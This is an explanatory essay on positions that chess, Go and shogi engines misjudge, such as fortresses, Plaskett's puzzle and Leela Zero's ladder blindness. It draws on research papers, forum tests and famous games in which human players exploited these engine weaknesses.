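The institute blamed the number of positions that three bishops create, and a test by Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, gives this some support. Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds when he removed two of the bishops, but not in a reasonable time when he removed only one. By a rough count, White's king on light squares and a single black bishop can form about 600 arrangements. Two bishops make about 8,000 and three about 60,000. With one bishop, the search soon runs into repeated positions, which count as draws, but with three it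 can keep finding new positions for much longer.

The engines scored the position as lost for White instead of level because of the material, not the size of the search. Zahavy and colleagues removed Black's queen, replaced the pawn on c4 with a bishop and added eight more white bishops on light squares. White can't attack anything on a dark square, so the position is still a draw, but a web version of Stockfish now scored it as winning for White.

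Penrose's position meets all three conditions for a blind spot. A short argument proves the draw, the engines' evaluations were far off at every depth people tried, and anyone can build variants. But it is a weak test of play. Friedel expected engines to draw easily as White, since they only have to move the king back and forth and leave the rooks alone. He preferred a study he had published in a computer magazine in 1992, in which White is eight pawns behind and can draw only by sacrificing more. An engine that misjudges that study picks the wrong move and loses.

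### Plaskett's puzzle and long calculation

Plaskett's puzzle appears in several of the same collections, but engines find it hard for a different reason. White looks lost on material until nearly the end. White gives two checks with the knight, leaves it to be captured, and promotes a pawn to a queen. Black wins the queen with a knight fork, leaving White with a bishop and a pawn against a bishop, two knights and four pawns. The white bishop keeps threatening checkmate, Black promotes two pawns to knights to hold it off, and the bishop still gives mate on move 14.

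Maharaj and colleagues recorded how many positions Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero had to search to find the mate in a corrected version of the puzzle:

| Starting point | Stockfish 14 | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle itself | About 1.9 billion | Not found in 60 million |
| After White's first move | About 500 million | 5.5 million |

The 60 million positions were a generous allowance for Leela, which evaluates each position much more slowly than Stockfish. On the hardware used in a major 2021 engine tournament, Stockfish could search about a thousand times as many positions as Leela. By that standard, Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela 34 times as much computation as Stockfish in this test.

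Stockfish was slow to find the mate because it searches moves less deeply if they come late in its list of candidates. The bishop check on the third move, which leaves the knight open to capture, probably comes near the end of that list because other moves keep more material. The mate is 29 half-moves away, and Stockfish found it at a nominal depth of about 40.

Leela spent 92% of its search on the wrong knight move, a capture of a pawn on e3. The winning knight check received 0.36%, or about 216,000 positions, according to the journal version of the paper. The first version had mistakenly given 7.4%, the same as the check's prior. Leela gave White only a 3% chance of winning after the capture, less than after the check, but the capture had a higher prior, at 16%. The paper also points to a part of Leela's network that predicts how long the game will last. Once every move looked lost, the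 search favoured the one that was predicted to prolong the game most.

Both engines at first gave confident but wrong evaluations of Plaskett's puzzle, as happens with Penrose's position. After one correct move was played for it in Plaskett's puzzle, Leela needed less than a tenth of its original search to find the mate. In Penrose's position, ten correct king moves change neither the material nor the locked pieces, and the engine still has to search almost as far to reach a draw. Plaskett's puzzle therefore shows only that an engine did not search the right line far enough.

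### A team of AlphaZero players

The largest test on positions of this kind is in *Diversifying AI*. Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a group of AlphaZero players with different styles could solve more puzzles than a single player. The group, called AZ_db, has ten players that share one neural network, and an extra input to the network specifies the player.

Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also received a bonus for putting their pieces in places that their teammates did not use. For player *i*, the bonus for a move is

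(1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ describes where the pieces stand after the move, ψᵢ is the average placement in player *i*'s games, and ψⱼ is the average for the teammate whose games are most similar. The distance between the two averages is d, and its target is ℓ. The bonus rewards positions that are typical of player *i* but not of its nearest teammate. It falls to zero when d reaches ℓ, so the players do not diverge at the expense of winning. In total, the team played as many training games as the single AlphaZero in the comparison.

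The researchers used five sets of puzzles:

- The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves. It includes Rudolph's problem, Plaskett's puzzle and several of Copeland's positions.
- The Penrose set is the collection of 53 positions with known verdicts. An engine gets credit if its expected score, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, is within 0.25 of the truth.
- The Hard TalkChess set has about 200 puzzles.
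- The Lichess set has 560 puzzles from games on the website of that name.
- The Strategic Test Suite has 1,088 positions that test long-term planning, with partial credit for second-best moves.

For each puzzle, all ten players ran their own search. The team then had to choose one answer without knowing the solution. The usual rule took the players whose expected result was within a small margin of the highest and picked the lowest of them, as a guard against overoptimism. The researchers also calculated an "oracle" score, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it. Nobody could use the oracle in practice, since it requires the answer, but it shows how many solutions the team found. With 100 million visits per search, the results were:

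| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Team, own choice | Team, oracle | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30% | 42% | 53% | 51% |
| Penrose | 45% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Hard TalkChess | 66% | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| Lichess | 94% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The gain on Hard TalkChess is the most convincing, because the set is fairly large and the team also beat AlphaZero by a wide margin with only a million visits. The gains on the two sets with many fortresses are small and uncertain. On the Challenge set, the gain of 12 percentage points is about two puzzles, and with a million visits the team scored 18% against AlphaZero's 29%. On the Penrose set, the team's own choice beat AlphaZero by two or three positions, and player 0 alone did as well as the team. The researchers trained only one full-sized version of each system, so some of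 these differences could come from chance in training.

The oracle also has an advantage unrelated to variety, because ten attempts at a puzzle are more likely to succeed than one. To control for this, the researchers used a smaller version of the system and let its best player try each Lichess puzzle several times with different random choices. A team of different players solved more puzzles than the best player did with the same number of attempts, whatever the team size or search length.

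The Penrose set includes two of Penrose's own positions, the one from 2017 and another with a similar idea. Some players in the team evaluated them correctly without having trained on them, while AlphaZero and other members evaluated them incorrectly.

The researchers looked more closely at how a smaller AlphaZero failed on these problems. In the 2017 position, its policy gave every legal move about the same probability, including the pawn moves that lose. Without search, its value network predicted a win for White, who has only a king and four pawns against nearly all of Black's pieces. After a search, the prediction changed to a loss for White. An engine that only overvalued material would have favoured Black in the first prediction too. That prediction looks more like the output of a network that has never encountered a similar position.

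### Training on the puzzles themselves

The researchers tested this explanation with self-play games that started from puzzle positions. The smaller AlphaZero learned to solve nearly all of the Penrose set, and its score on the Challenge set rose from 12% to 76%. The score reached 88% when some games also started from later stages of the puzzles, and 94% when the researchers made AlphaZero choose its early moves more randomly. These two changes helped because a puzzle with one winning line gives no useful feedback until a game happens to follow that line.

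AlphaZero learned the solutions by playing from the positions and observing the results. This is an ordinary computation, so the result is also a reply to Penrose. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that people and engines approach these positions differently, but that nothing about the positions is beyond a computer.

To find out whether the network had learned more than the individual positions, the researchers trained it on 36 positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the remaining 17, using two different splits. With a random split, the network had usually trained on close relatives of the test positions, and it got 15 of the 17 right. When the researchers instead held back Penrose's 2017 position and all 16 of its variants for the test, it got 2 right.

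The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "draw" every time would also get about 15 out of 17 in a random split. In the second test, the network trained on 36 positions, 31 of them draws, and then failed on nearly all of the 17 test positions, 15 of which were draws. This suggests it had not simply learned to call every strange, blocked position a draw. It had learned about particular structures and their close variants, and this did not carry over to a new structure that is drawn for a similar reason.

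An unfamiliar position can be difficult for a self-taught engine even if it requires only simple reasoning. Self-play from that position corrects the engine's error there and in similar positions, but someone first has to find the position and add it to the training.

### Why these collections give no failure rate

Collectors keep these positions because engines fail on them, so a score on such a set is a poor measure of how often an engine is wrong. Suppose an engine misjudges one position in 10,000. A collector tests it on a million positions and keeps the 100 it gets wrong. The engine scores 0% on this set, although it was right 99.99% of the time. A second engine that makes just as many mistakes, but in other positions, would score nearly 100%, only because the collector chose the positions by testing the first engine.

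The Lichess set shows how much the selection matters. The DeepMind researchers took the 20,000 hardest of three million puzzles and kept 560 that Stockfish 15 failed to solve in a search of 10,000 positions. With 20 minutes per move, the same engine solved 99.9% of them. Stockfish had also checked the puzzles that supplied the answers, so a position it could never solve was unlikely to be included.

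Other collectors removed positions that engines could not solve. A post in the *Computer Chess Club Archives* describes an endgame set whose compiler ran five strong engines on 200 positions and discarded the five positions that none of them solved. Karger, by contrast, took positions from earlier collections if they were difficult enough and had only one solution. Because of this difference in selection, an engine could do well on the first set and badly on the second even if it played every type of ending equally well.

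The collections also overlap. Copeland drew on Hard TalkChess, the DeepMind researchers drew on Copeland, and both Rudolph's problem and Plaskett's puzzle reappear in Karger's set. An engine's failure on a position that appears in three collections should therefore be counted as one failure.

A hand-built set is more informative when only the search time changes between tests. Most positions that depend on a long calculation can be solved with more time or a newer engine. Stockfish 14 solved the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, according to the first version of the study by Maharaj and colleagues. Stockfish 15 solves seven-eighths of Hard TalkChess in 20 minutes per move. Stockfish 17.1 did very poorly on Karger's set in short searches, but Karger found that it did much better with about ten minutes per position.

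Blocked positions have remained difficult for engines longer. Crystal, a version of Stockfish that discards fewer moves and includes code for detecting fortresses, misjudged 22 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set after 20 minutes on each, only one fewer than Stockfish 15.

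## Ladders and liberties in Go that Leela Zero misread

Unlike fortresses in chess, which are rare, ladders come up in ordinary games of Go and are among the first tactics beginners learn to read. Leela Zero misread ladders for much of its development, even after it had become stronger than the amateurs testing it. Players also found positions in which it missed that a large group was one move from capture. A person can find the right answer in both cases by counting liberties.

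### How a ladder works

Go players name a point by its column, lettered from A to T without the I, and its row, numbered from the bottom. Suppose Black has a single stone on F4, with white stones on E4, E5 and F3. The black stone has two liberties, F5 and G4, and White can start a ladder:

| Move | Black's remaining liberties |
|---|---|
| 1. White G4 | F5 |
| 2. Black F5 | F6 and G5 |
| 3. White F6 | G5 |
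| 4. Black G5 | G6 and H5 |
| 5. White H5 | G6 |
| 6. Black G6 | G7 and H6 |

After move 6, the front of the black chain has the same shape as after move 2, but one row higher and one column further right. White has to give each atari from the correct side. If White played G5 on move 3, Black would extend to F6 and have three liberties, so White could no longer give atari.

On an empty board the chase runs diagonally to the edge, where Black runs out of room and White captures the whole chain. If Black has a stone on the path at Q16, called a ladder breaker, the chain eventually reaches Q15, connects to that stone and has four liberties. White is then left with a long line of scattered stones, and Black can often attack two of them at once.

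A ladder can cross the whole board, so a stone in one corner can decide a fight in the opposite corner. In an opening example from the Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023), a long sequence in the lower right is standard play only if White's ladder works, and a black stone on C16, in the upper left, breaks the ladder.

A beginner can read a ladder by repeating three steps:

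1. Extend the fleeing group onto its last liberty and count its liberties again.
2. If it has three or more, or if the extension put a chasing stone in atari, it normally escapes. If it has only one, the attacker captures it.
3. If it has two, give atari on the side that makes the group turn, and go back to step 1.

A ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves to read, but each side has only one sensible move per turn, so there are no branches to remember.

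*Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread started by MikeKyle, discusses why engines struggle with ladders. John Fairbairn replied that people do not read out most ladders but use a shortcut called the "rule of six". The stones that matter lie in a strip six diagonals wide, with two diagonals for the fleeing stones, two for the chasing stones and one more on each side. The first stone in the strip usually decides the result. If it belongs to the fleeing side, the ladder fails, and otherwise it works. Uberdude, a British 4-dan (a strong amateur grade), answered that he did not use the rule and was not sure what it was, so a player can read ladders well without it.

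### Why self-play taught ladders late

DeepMind gave the original AlphaGo two inputs that marked working ladders. It removed them for AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and was the basis for Leela Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) cites DeepMind's observation that networks trained this way learn ladders very late, whereas people learn them at the start.

In January 2018, forum member Uberdude pointed out in *Leela Zero Stuck* that an early Leela Zero was having trouble with ladders against a human opponent online. Bill Spight, another member, attributed this to self-play, in which neither side could tell whether a ladder worked, so neither played it out. A player called moha objected that some ladders would still be played, because the side that was behind had a reason to gamble on a ladder it couldn't read.

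Another contributor, kwhyte, expected the network to treat every unclear ladder as working at first. Running from a ladder that works loses more stones with every move, which is usually worse than chasing a ladder that fails. On this account, a network that cannot tell the two apart does best on average by treating all ladders as working.

Players reported that engines had fixed biases about ladders, but the biases differed between engines. Uberdude recalled that Leela Zero, around its 157th network, tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they failed, so each went wrong in positions that the other got right. According to moha, Leela Zero's bias had also swung back and forth, probably depending on whether ladders had mostly won or lost in recent training games. The way the project chose new networks may have contributed. It stopped test matches early if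 one side took a big lead, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones, and ladders produced quick wins.

These accounts are players' recollections and guesses. To find out how a particular network handled a ladder, someone had to test it on the same ladder with and without a breaker.

### Seven networks and two matched positions

In 2020, the Australian 3-dan player xela tested how seven Leela Zero networks from different stages of the project read ladders. *How LZ reads out ladders* reports the tests, which used a modified Leela Zero that recorded every variation it searched, in order, along with the numbers behind each choice. xela had described this modified version earlier, in *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*.

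The test used the corner described above, with a black stone on F4 that White can put in atari by playing G4. The corner was the same in both positions, and each had four more stones elsewhere. In the first position, a white stone on R16 stood in the ladder's path and the ladder worked. In the second, a black stone on Q16 broke it. xela tested both positions from both sides:

- If the ladder works, White must start it with G4, and Black must then play somewhere else.
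- If the ladder is broken, White must not start it. If White does, Black must run to F5.

Each network searched each of the four cases with 2,000 visits, which made 28 tests. The results with White to move were these:

| Network | Blocks | Policy for G4, ladder works | Policy for G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder works | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | C3 (wrong) | C3 |
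| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | G4 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | G4 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | G4 | G4 (wrong) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | G4 | G4 (wrong) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | G4 | G4 (wrong) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | G4 | H3 |

When the ladder works, the correct move is G4, and its policy value rises from 28% in the oldest network to 97% in the newest. The first six networks gave G4 almost the same value when the ladder was broken, so the early part of this rise doesn't show progress in reading ladders. Until network 258, the policy was learning that G4 is a natural move in this corner, and the distant stones hardly affected the move's value.

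The size of the networks is part of the reason. A block contains two layers, and in each layer a point receives information only from itself and its eight neighbours. Each block therefore carries information at most two points further, and the input layer adds one more. With five blocks, information can travel at most 11 points, but the breaker on Q16 is 12 rows above G4. The six-block network could just reach it, and the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks could reach it easily. Their policies did not respond to it either, so having enough blocks did not ensure that a network learned to detect the breaker.

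### How the small and middle-sized networks failed

Network 45 failed both cases where the ladder works and passed both where it is broken. It chose C3 for White and F5 for Black whether or not the breaker was there, so half of its answers were bound to be right.

Leela Zero's search tried the ladder but often gave atari from the wrong side, which lets the stone escape. When xela let it run for a million visits with White to move in the first position, it spent 967,909 on C3 and 13,831 on G4. It estimated White's chance of winning at 37.5% after C3 and 35.4% after G4. The PUCT rule would divide the visits roughly this way. With the constant *c* close to 1, the bonus for G4 had shrunk to about 0.02 by then, which matches the gap between the two estimates. The gap was slowly closing with more visits but remained after a million.

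Networks 57 and 91 passed all four cases. Their policies could not distinguish the two positions, so both networks had to search the ladder, and they followed it to the end. In the broken ladder, network 57 took just over 500 visits to rate C3 above G4.

Even so, network 91 evaluated the working ladder poorly until the very end. One move before White captured the entire chain, the value network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. Four search visits lowered this to 17%, and once the capturing move was on the board, the network gave White a 100% chance. Nearly all the information about the ladder therefore had to come from the search.

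The larger networks 116, 157 and 173 did worse than these two small ones. They handled the working ladder correctly but also started the broken one, using 1,852 to 1,983 of their 2,000 visits on G4. xela reports that they also failed the broken ladder from Black's side.

Network 116's search record shows how this happened. After White's G4, its policy gave 40% and 31% to black moves in other corners and only 6% to F5, the running move. The search spent 34 visits on running and followed the ladder about halfway to the breaker. There the network gave White a 79% chance of winning, and the search turned to other moves. A less selective policy would have kept the search going to the breaker. The policy had become selective enough to discard most moves but still did not account for the breaker.

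Self-play may have encouraged this. xela noticed that even when the policy gave the first running move a low value, it usually favoured continuing once that move was played. A strong network seldom starts running from a ladder that works, so in its training games a player who has already run once is usually right to keep running.

### Was the largest network reading the ladder?

Network 258 got all four cases right with almost no search. It gave G4 four visits in the broken ladder and gave Black's running move none in the working ladder. xela concluded that the network could judge the ladder at a glance, "at least for this position", and wanted to test many more positions.

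Uberdude also suggested that the network might have learned only that a ladder heading for the top right is good for Black if Black has a stone there. To test this, he proposed moving the breaking stones left one point at a time to see whether the network's answer changed when they stopped breaking the ladder, and how sharply. By the rule of six, the two black stones in that corner would still break the ladder after one step but not after the second. A network with only a rough association would change its answer gradually or in the wrong place. xela liked the idea and promised to try it, but did not post a result in the thread.

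Another member, ez4u, found a related failure in a later network, number 266. He started from the position in which the ladder works, let White play G4, and then had Black place a new breaker on P15, which threatens to run from the ladder. At first the search switched between White replies at F5, which captures the stone at once, and Q14, which does nothing to repair the ladder. By 100,000 visits it had settled on Q14. ez4u let it run to 1.3 million visits, and only three of them tried Black's running move after Q14. When he played that move on the board himself, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 visits.

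The search could therefore read the ladder easily once it started there, but the policy had almost completely excluded it. A 15-block KataGo network, which receives ladder information as an input, handled the same position in 252 visits. ez4u's experiment shows that a correct judgement in xela's two positions did not carry over reliably to a new breaker on the same path, although it used a different network from xela's and was not the gradual experiment that Uberdude had proposed.

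### A ladder mistake in a real game

These failures also happened in games. In *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude*, xela discusses a game that Uberdude played with Leela Zero's network 195. The engine had 15 seconds per move, enough for about 3,000 visits, and started a broken ladder. Uberdude found that it needed 11,000 visits to detect this and avoid the atari.

The search also has to solve the same ladder again in each variation. David Wu, KataGo's author, explains that an engine can read a ladder correctly in one variation and misjudge it in the next because the search doesn't carry the result over. A person reads the ladder once and checks it again only if a new stone might change it. With dozens or hundreds of variations, many of them several moves deep, few copies of the ladder get enough visits for the search to solve them. So an engine can solve a ladder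 on the board and still choose a bad move because it misread the same ladder deeper in the tree.

The atari in Uberdude's game, which the players first took for a blunder, was a good move if White followed it up correctly. White could make the ladder work by cutting in the lower left corner, on G2. Wu analysed the position with KataGo and found that White should play exactly two steps of the ladder before cutting. If White cuts first, Black can give up the ladder and lose little.

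In the game, Leela Zero abandoned the ladder after one step, which left Black with a 69% chance of winning by KataGo's estimate. The engines had trouble finding the cut at G2 because their policies gave it so little weight. KataGo's policy gave it less than 0.1%, and its search first examined the move after about 15,000 visits. Network 258 needed about 10,000. Uberdude thought that most amateurs of about his level could find the idea of cutting in the corner, though he and the others needed the engine to settle the timing. The position is a useful warning about test positions because the ladder was broken, but starting it was not a mistake.

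### ELF OpenGo's ladder scenarios

xela's test covers one ladder in one direction. Tian and colleagues used a larger set to follow their engine through training. They had entered an early version of ELF OpenGo on a server where Go programs play each other, and they collected 100 games from it that contained ladders. From each game they took the position in which the ladder was decided, and rotated and reflected it to produce eight versions.

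Tian and colleagues tested networks from throughout the training run, once with 1,600 visits per move and once with 6,400. The mistake rates, which the paper gives only as a chart, fluctuated considerably. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, stayed constant. Both times they lowered the rate, ladder play got worse before recovering. The engine made fewer mistakes with 6,400 visits, but it still made some at the end of training.

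The engine was extremely strong despite misreading ladders. The early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and the final network was about 150 Elo points stronger. The engine's evaluation fell suddenly in some of the games against professionals, and Tian and colleagues name ladders as one of the weaknesses behind such drops. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but could not keep it.

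Like the scores on the chess collections, these mistake rates do not measure how often the engine fails in ordinary games. The changes during training are more informative, because the positions stayed the same. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. They did not test this, and a high error rate alone cannot show it, since a network with a general but unreliable method would also make mistakes.

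Two later studies confirm that ladders are unusually hard for such networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested whether a simple classifier could predict Go terms from a network's internal activity. Of the four terms for patterns of stones, "ladder" was by far the hardest to predict. It was easier to predict from a network trained by reinforcement learning than from one trained to imitate human moves, which also often misplayed ladders. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a ten-block convolutional network recognised ladders in human games with 59% accuracy, compared with 80% for one that included transformer blocks, which connect distant points directly.

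### One channel that registers ladder breakers

In 2023, interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, looked for the part of Leela Zero that responds to ladder breakers. They used its largest network, which has 40 blocks. After each block, the network holds 256 board-sized grids of numbers, called channels. They switched off the search and examined only the policy.

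They built 50 pairs of boards, each pair showing the same ladder with and without a breaker, and measured the probability that the policy gave to the move continuing the chase. The average, calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities, was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network responded to the breaker in these positions, as network 258 did in xela's test.

To find out which channels were responsible, they ran the network on a board without a breaker but replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker. They then measured how far the output moved toward the answer for the breaker:

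effect = (L_patched − L_clear) / (L_breaker − L_clear)

L is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means the replaced numbers made no difference, and an effect of 1 means they accounted for the whole change.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 0.799, compared with 0.157 for the next most important channel. By the averages above, this lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%, even though no breaker is on the board. The replacement changed only 1,805 numbers, five grids of 361 points each. Information moves only two points per block, so the channel registered the breaker almost as early as it could.

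This is good evidence that the network uses a specific internal signal for ladder breakers, and against the idea that it had merely memorised whole boards. But the signal does not indicate whether there is a ladder. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, channel 118 barely changed, but the policy changed completely. Some other part of the network must detect that a ladder is starting and combine this with the signal about the breaker. The researchers did not find out how.

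It also did not explain how the signal arises. The researchers identified 154 combinations of block and channel that helped produce it, but together they accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. They mapped channel 118 for ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. The network has to learn each direction separately, and follow-up work found similar channels for the other directions.

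The signal also covers only part of the problem. The first five blocks can carry information at most 11 points, so they could not have connected G4 with the breaker 12 rows away in xela's test. Reading a ladder that long must also involve later blocks. The researchers used only two starting lengths, because the network judged ladders much less accurately when they began with fewer or more stones already in place. Ladders with more stones in place should be easier, since less remains to be read, and a procedure like the beginner's would work at any length. The researchers attributed the weakness on longer ladders to the training data, where such ladders were rare because strong players almost never play them out.

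### Large groups in atari

Wu found that reading ladders and counting liberties are separate difficulties for a network. The groups in a ladder are mostly small when the engine has to judge it, and networks count the liberties of small groups well. Giving the network liberty counts as input did not noticeably improve its ladder reading. Wu thinks the hard part is learning that a distant stone along a diagonal matters even when the board between it and the ladder is empty.

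Large groups cause trouble with counting liberties, although the procedure is simple in principle. A program can start from any stone in the group, mark every connected stone of the same colour, and then count each empty point next to the marked stones once.

To count a group's liberties, a convolutional network has to pass partial information from neighbour to neighbour, because it has no list of marked stones. This takes few steps in a compact group. But two stones in a long, winding group may be close together on the board and far apart along the chain, and the only liberty may be at the other end. The network must also count an empty point only once if it touches the group in two places.

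Leela Zero's users used issue 877 on the project's public tracker to collect positions in which the engine failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a particular move would put it in atari. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper about programs trained to beat KataGo, includes this among the known weaknesses of Go engines and reports that they occasionally miss a capture available on their own move or the opponent's next one, even when this requires no long variation.

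These cases are easy to judge because a group is in atari when it has only one liberty, and nobody can dispute the count. Ladders are harder to judge because a broken ladder can still be worth starting, as in Uberdude's game. Search can correct a miscounted liberty quickly if it explores the capture, since the captured stones are then removed from the board, but a low prior can keep it from exploring that move.

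In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player reports a similar case with network 203. Leela Zero was playing White in a handicap game against the engine PhoenixGo and estimated its chance of winning at up to 90%. It favored an atari that also filled one of White's own liberties. After Black's answer, White had to defend at once, because Black could use a stone that looked dead. Leela Zero still missed this when the player raised the search to 10,000 visits.

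Spight suggested in the same thread that the immediate threat made the atari look valuable and that the search was too shallow in the local fight to find the danger. The report covers one position, and the player did not try a much longer search, so it is weaker evidence than a class of positions like the one in issue 877.

### What a network may be counting

Wu concluded from the positions in issue 877 that networks learn layers of heuristics for counting liberties, which work almost all the time, rather than a general, correct method. Training cannot correct the errors in every unusual shape and combination, because there are so many and some hardly ever occur. In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he gave a similar explanation for a more serious error with cyclic groups, whose stones form a large ring.

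He also doubts that a network's main internal count is of liberties as the rules define them. Strong players mostly care about what he calls fighting liberties, meaning the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Suppose a group has two liberties. One is an eye, and the other is an outside point where an opposing stone would be in atari unless the opponent first played a connecting move. To capture the group, the opponent has to play the connecting move, fill the outside liberty and then fill the eye. That takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties but only two actual ones.

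The number of fighting liberties can also depend on which neighbour a group is racing against. A group might have four against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the moves needed to attack it help in only one of the two races. A ko, a position in which the players could keep recapturing single stones, can make any whole number misleading. Researchers who searched a network for a plain count of liberties might therefore find something that did not match the rulebook count, even when the network evaluated the fight correctly. Wu recommended that they study eyes first, since a group either has an eye or does not, and a network only has to count up to two of them.

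Fighting liberties can explain why a network would treat a group with two liberties as if it had three, but they don't explain the mistakes in issue 877, which involved groups in atari. A group in atari has one liberty by either count, because the opponent can capture it with one move (unless the ko rule forbids it for a turn).

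## Players who steered whole games into an engine's weakness

Composers and testers set up most of the positions described so far by hand. To beat an engine in a game, a player has to begin from the normal starting position and reach a position the engine misjudges, while the engine chooses half the moves. An exploit is a method for reaching such a position and winning after the engine makes a mistake.

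An exploit requires the engine to reach the position through its own choice of moves and to misjudge it badly enough to lose the game, not just a few points. The method also has to work more than once, since a single win can come from luck or one brilliant calculation.

The chance of meeting both of the first two conditions is the product of their separate chances. If a player can steer one game in four into a certain kind of position and wins one in five of those games, the player wins only 5% of all games this way, even if the engine misjudges the position in every game.

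A Chinese video showed two strong engines, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudging positions with cyclic groups. In an online discussion with Wu, a member of the team that trained a program to beat KataGo thought this was a bad sign for both engines, but pointed out that misjudged test positions do not prove that anyone could beat them this way from the start of a game. Wu had tried such positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three made very large errors. He suggested that an engine's style might happen to make the ring of stones easier or harder to build, so two engines with the same blind spot need not be equally easy to beat.

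### Closed positions in chess

A chess fortress only saves a draw, but players found that engines sometimes open blocked positions at the wrong moment.

Garry Kasparov exploited an engine's weakness in closed positions in November 2003, in the third game of a match against the program X3D Fritz. He locked the centre with pawns and prepared an advance on one wing, while the program moved its pieces back and forth aimlessly. Kasparov won the game easily, though the match ended 2–2.

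Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 win against Rybka, in a three-minute game on the Internet Chess Club, is a more extreme example. Nakamura blocked the position, gave up material and then shuffled his pieces. Rybka was ahead on material and scored the position in its favour, so as the fifty-move limit approached, it avoided the draw with a move that reset the count. That move also opened the position, and Nakamura broke through. He won after 271 moves, having promoted several pawns to bishops instead of queens.

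The fifty-move rule can lead an engine to make a bad pawn move because the engine scores a draw as 0. Suppose it scores its blocked position as +1.5. Once its search reaches the draw, every waiting move scores 0. A pawn move that loses a pawn but resets the count might score +0.5, so the engine plays it. If the engine has overrated its position by two points, the true value after that move is −1.5.

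This comes close to a full exploit. The engine entered the blocked position without being forced, its overvaluation of material led directly to the losing move, and the same error occurs in blocked positions generally. It is less clear how often the method worked, because players share the spectacular wins and not the attempts in which the engine opened the position in time and won. The speed of the game also mattered, since Nakamura could make waiting moves almost instantly, while Rybka had less than a second per move on average.

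### A bishop trap in shogi

In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can drop captured pieces back on the board as their own. In April 2015, the professional Chikara Akutsu played the program AWAKE in the last game of a match between five professionals and five programs, with the score at 2–2. He left a gap behind his own lines so that AWAKE would drop a bishop there. The bishop could promote but not escape, so Akutsu could eventually surround and capture it.

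AWAKE dropped the bishop. Its developer resigned on its behalf after only 21 moves, and the professionals won the match 3–2.

The trap depends on the horizon effect. The program's search reached the valuable promotion but not the capture many moves later. An amateur had used the same trap to beat AWAKE a few weeks earlier, at a public event that offered a million yen for a win. Under the match rules, the professionals received a copy of the program to practise on and developers could not change it afterwards, so Akutsu could be fairly sure the trap still worked.

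The developer resigned before Akutsu's game was played out, but the amateur's win had already shown that the error could lose a game. This is the clearest exploit among these early cases, because two people used it against the same program. It is also narrow, since it needs one particular gap on one particular square and a somewhat longer search would remove it.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. In the fourth, Lee was behind when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly, played several weak moves and resigned after move 180.

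Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the same day that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that the estimate did not collapse until around move 87. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo's policy network had given Lee's move 78 a probability of about one in ten thousand. With a probability that low, the search would have spent very little effort on the move before Lee played it.

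Players who analysed the game afterwards found that a correct reply would have kept Black ahead. Lee's move worked because that reply was hard to find. So the engine misjudged one complicated fight rather than a class of positions that a person could settle with a rule. In that respect the game resembles Plaskett's puzzle more than Rudolph's locked pawns.

Lee tried to use what he had learned. He said after the game that AlphaGo seemed weaker as Black and responded poorly to unexpected moves. He asked to play Black in the last game, giving up the side he thought was easier, and lost. Unlike Akutsu, he had no copy of the program to practise on. In 2024, he compared the match to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

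DeepMind had looked for weaknesses before the match. After AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, the company took him on as an adviser, and he played the program regularly. A documentary about the match shows him finding a serious weakness, and David Silver, who led the research, explaining that AlphaGo could be completely wrong about certain kinds of position. An expert had therefore already helped search for blind spots during the development of the first Go engine to beat a top professional, but that search did not find them all. After the fourth game, Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses it needed to address (Fortune, 2016).

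### Twenty games against ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo made errors in its games against professionals, but they were too small to decide the results. Tian and colleagues invited four players ranked in the world's top 30: Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan. Each played five games. The engine took 50 seconds per move on a single graphics card, enough for about 80,000 visits, and did not calculate during its opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit, and the researchers paid them substantially more if they won. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six.

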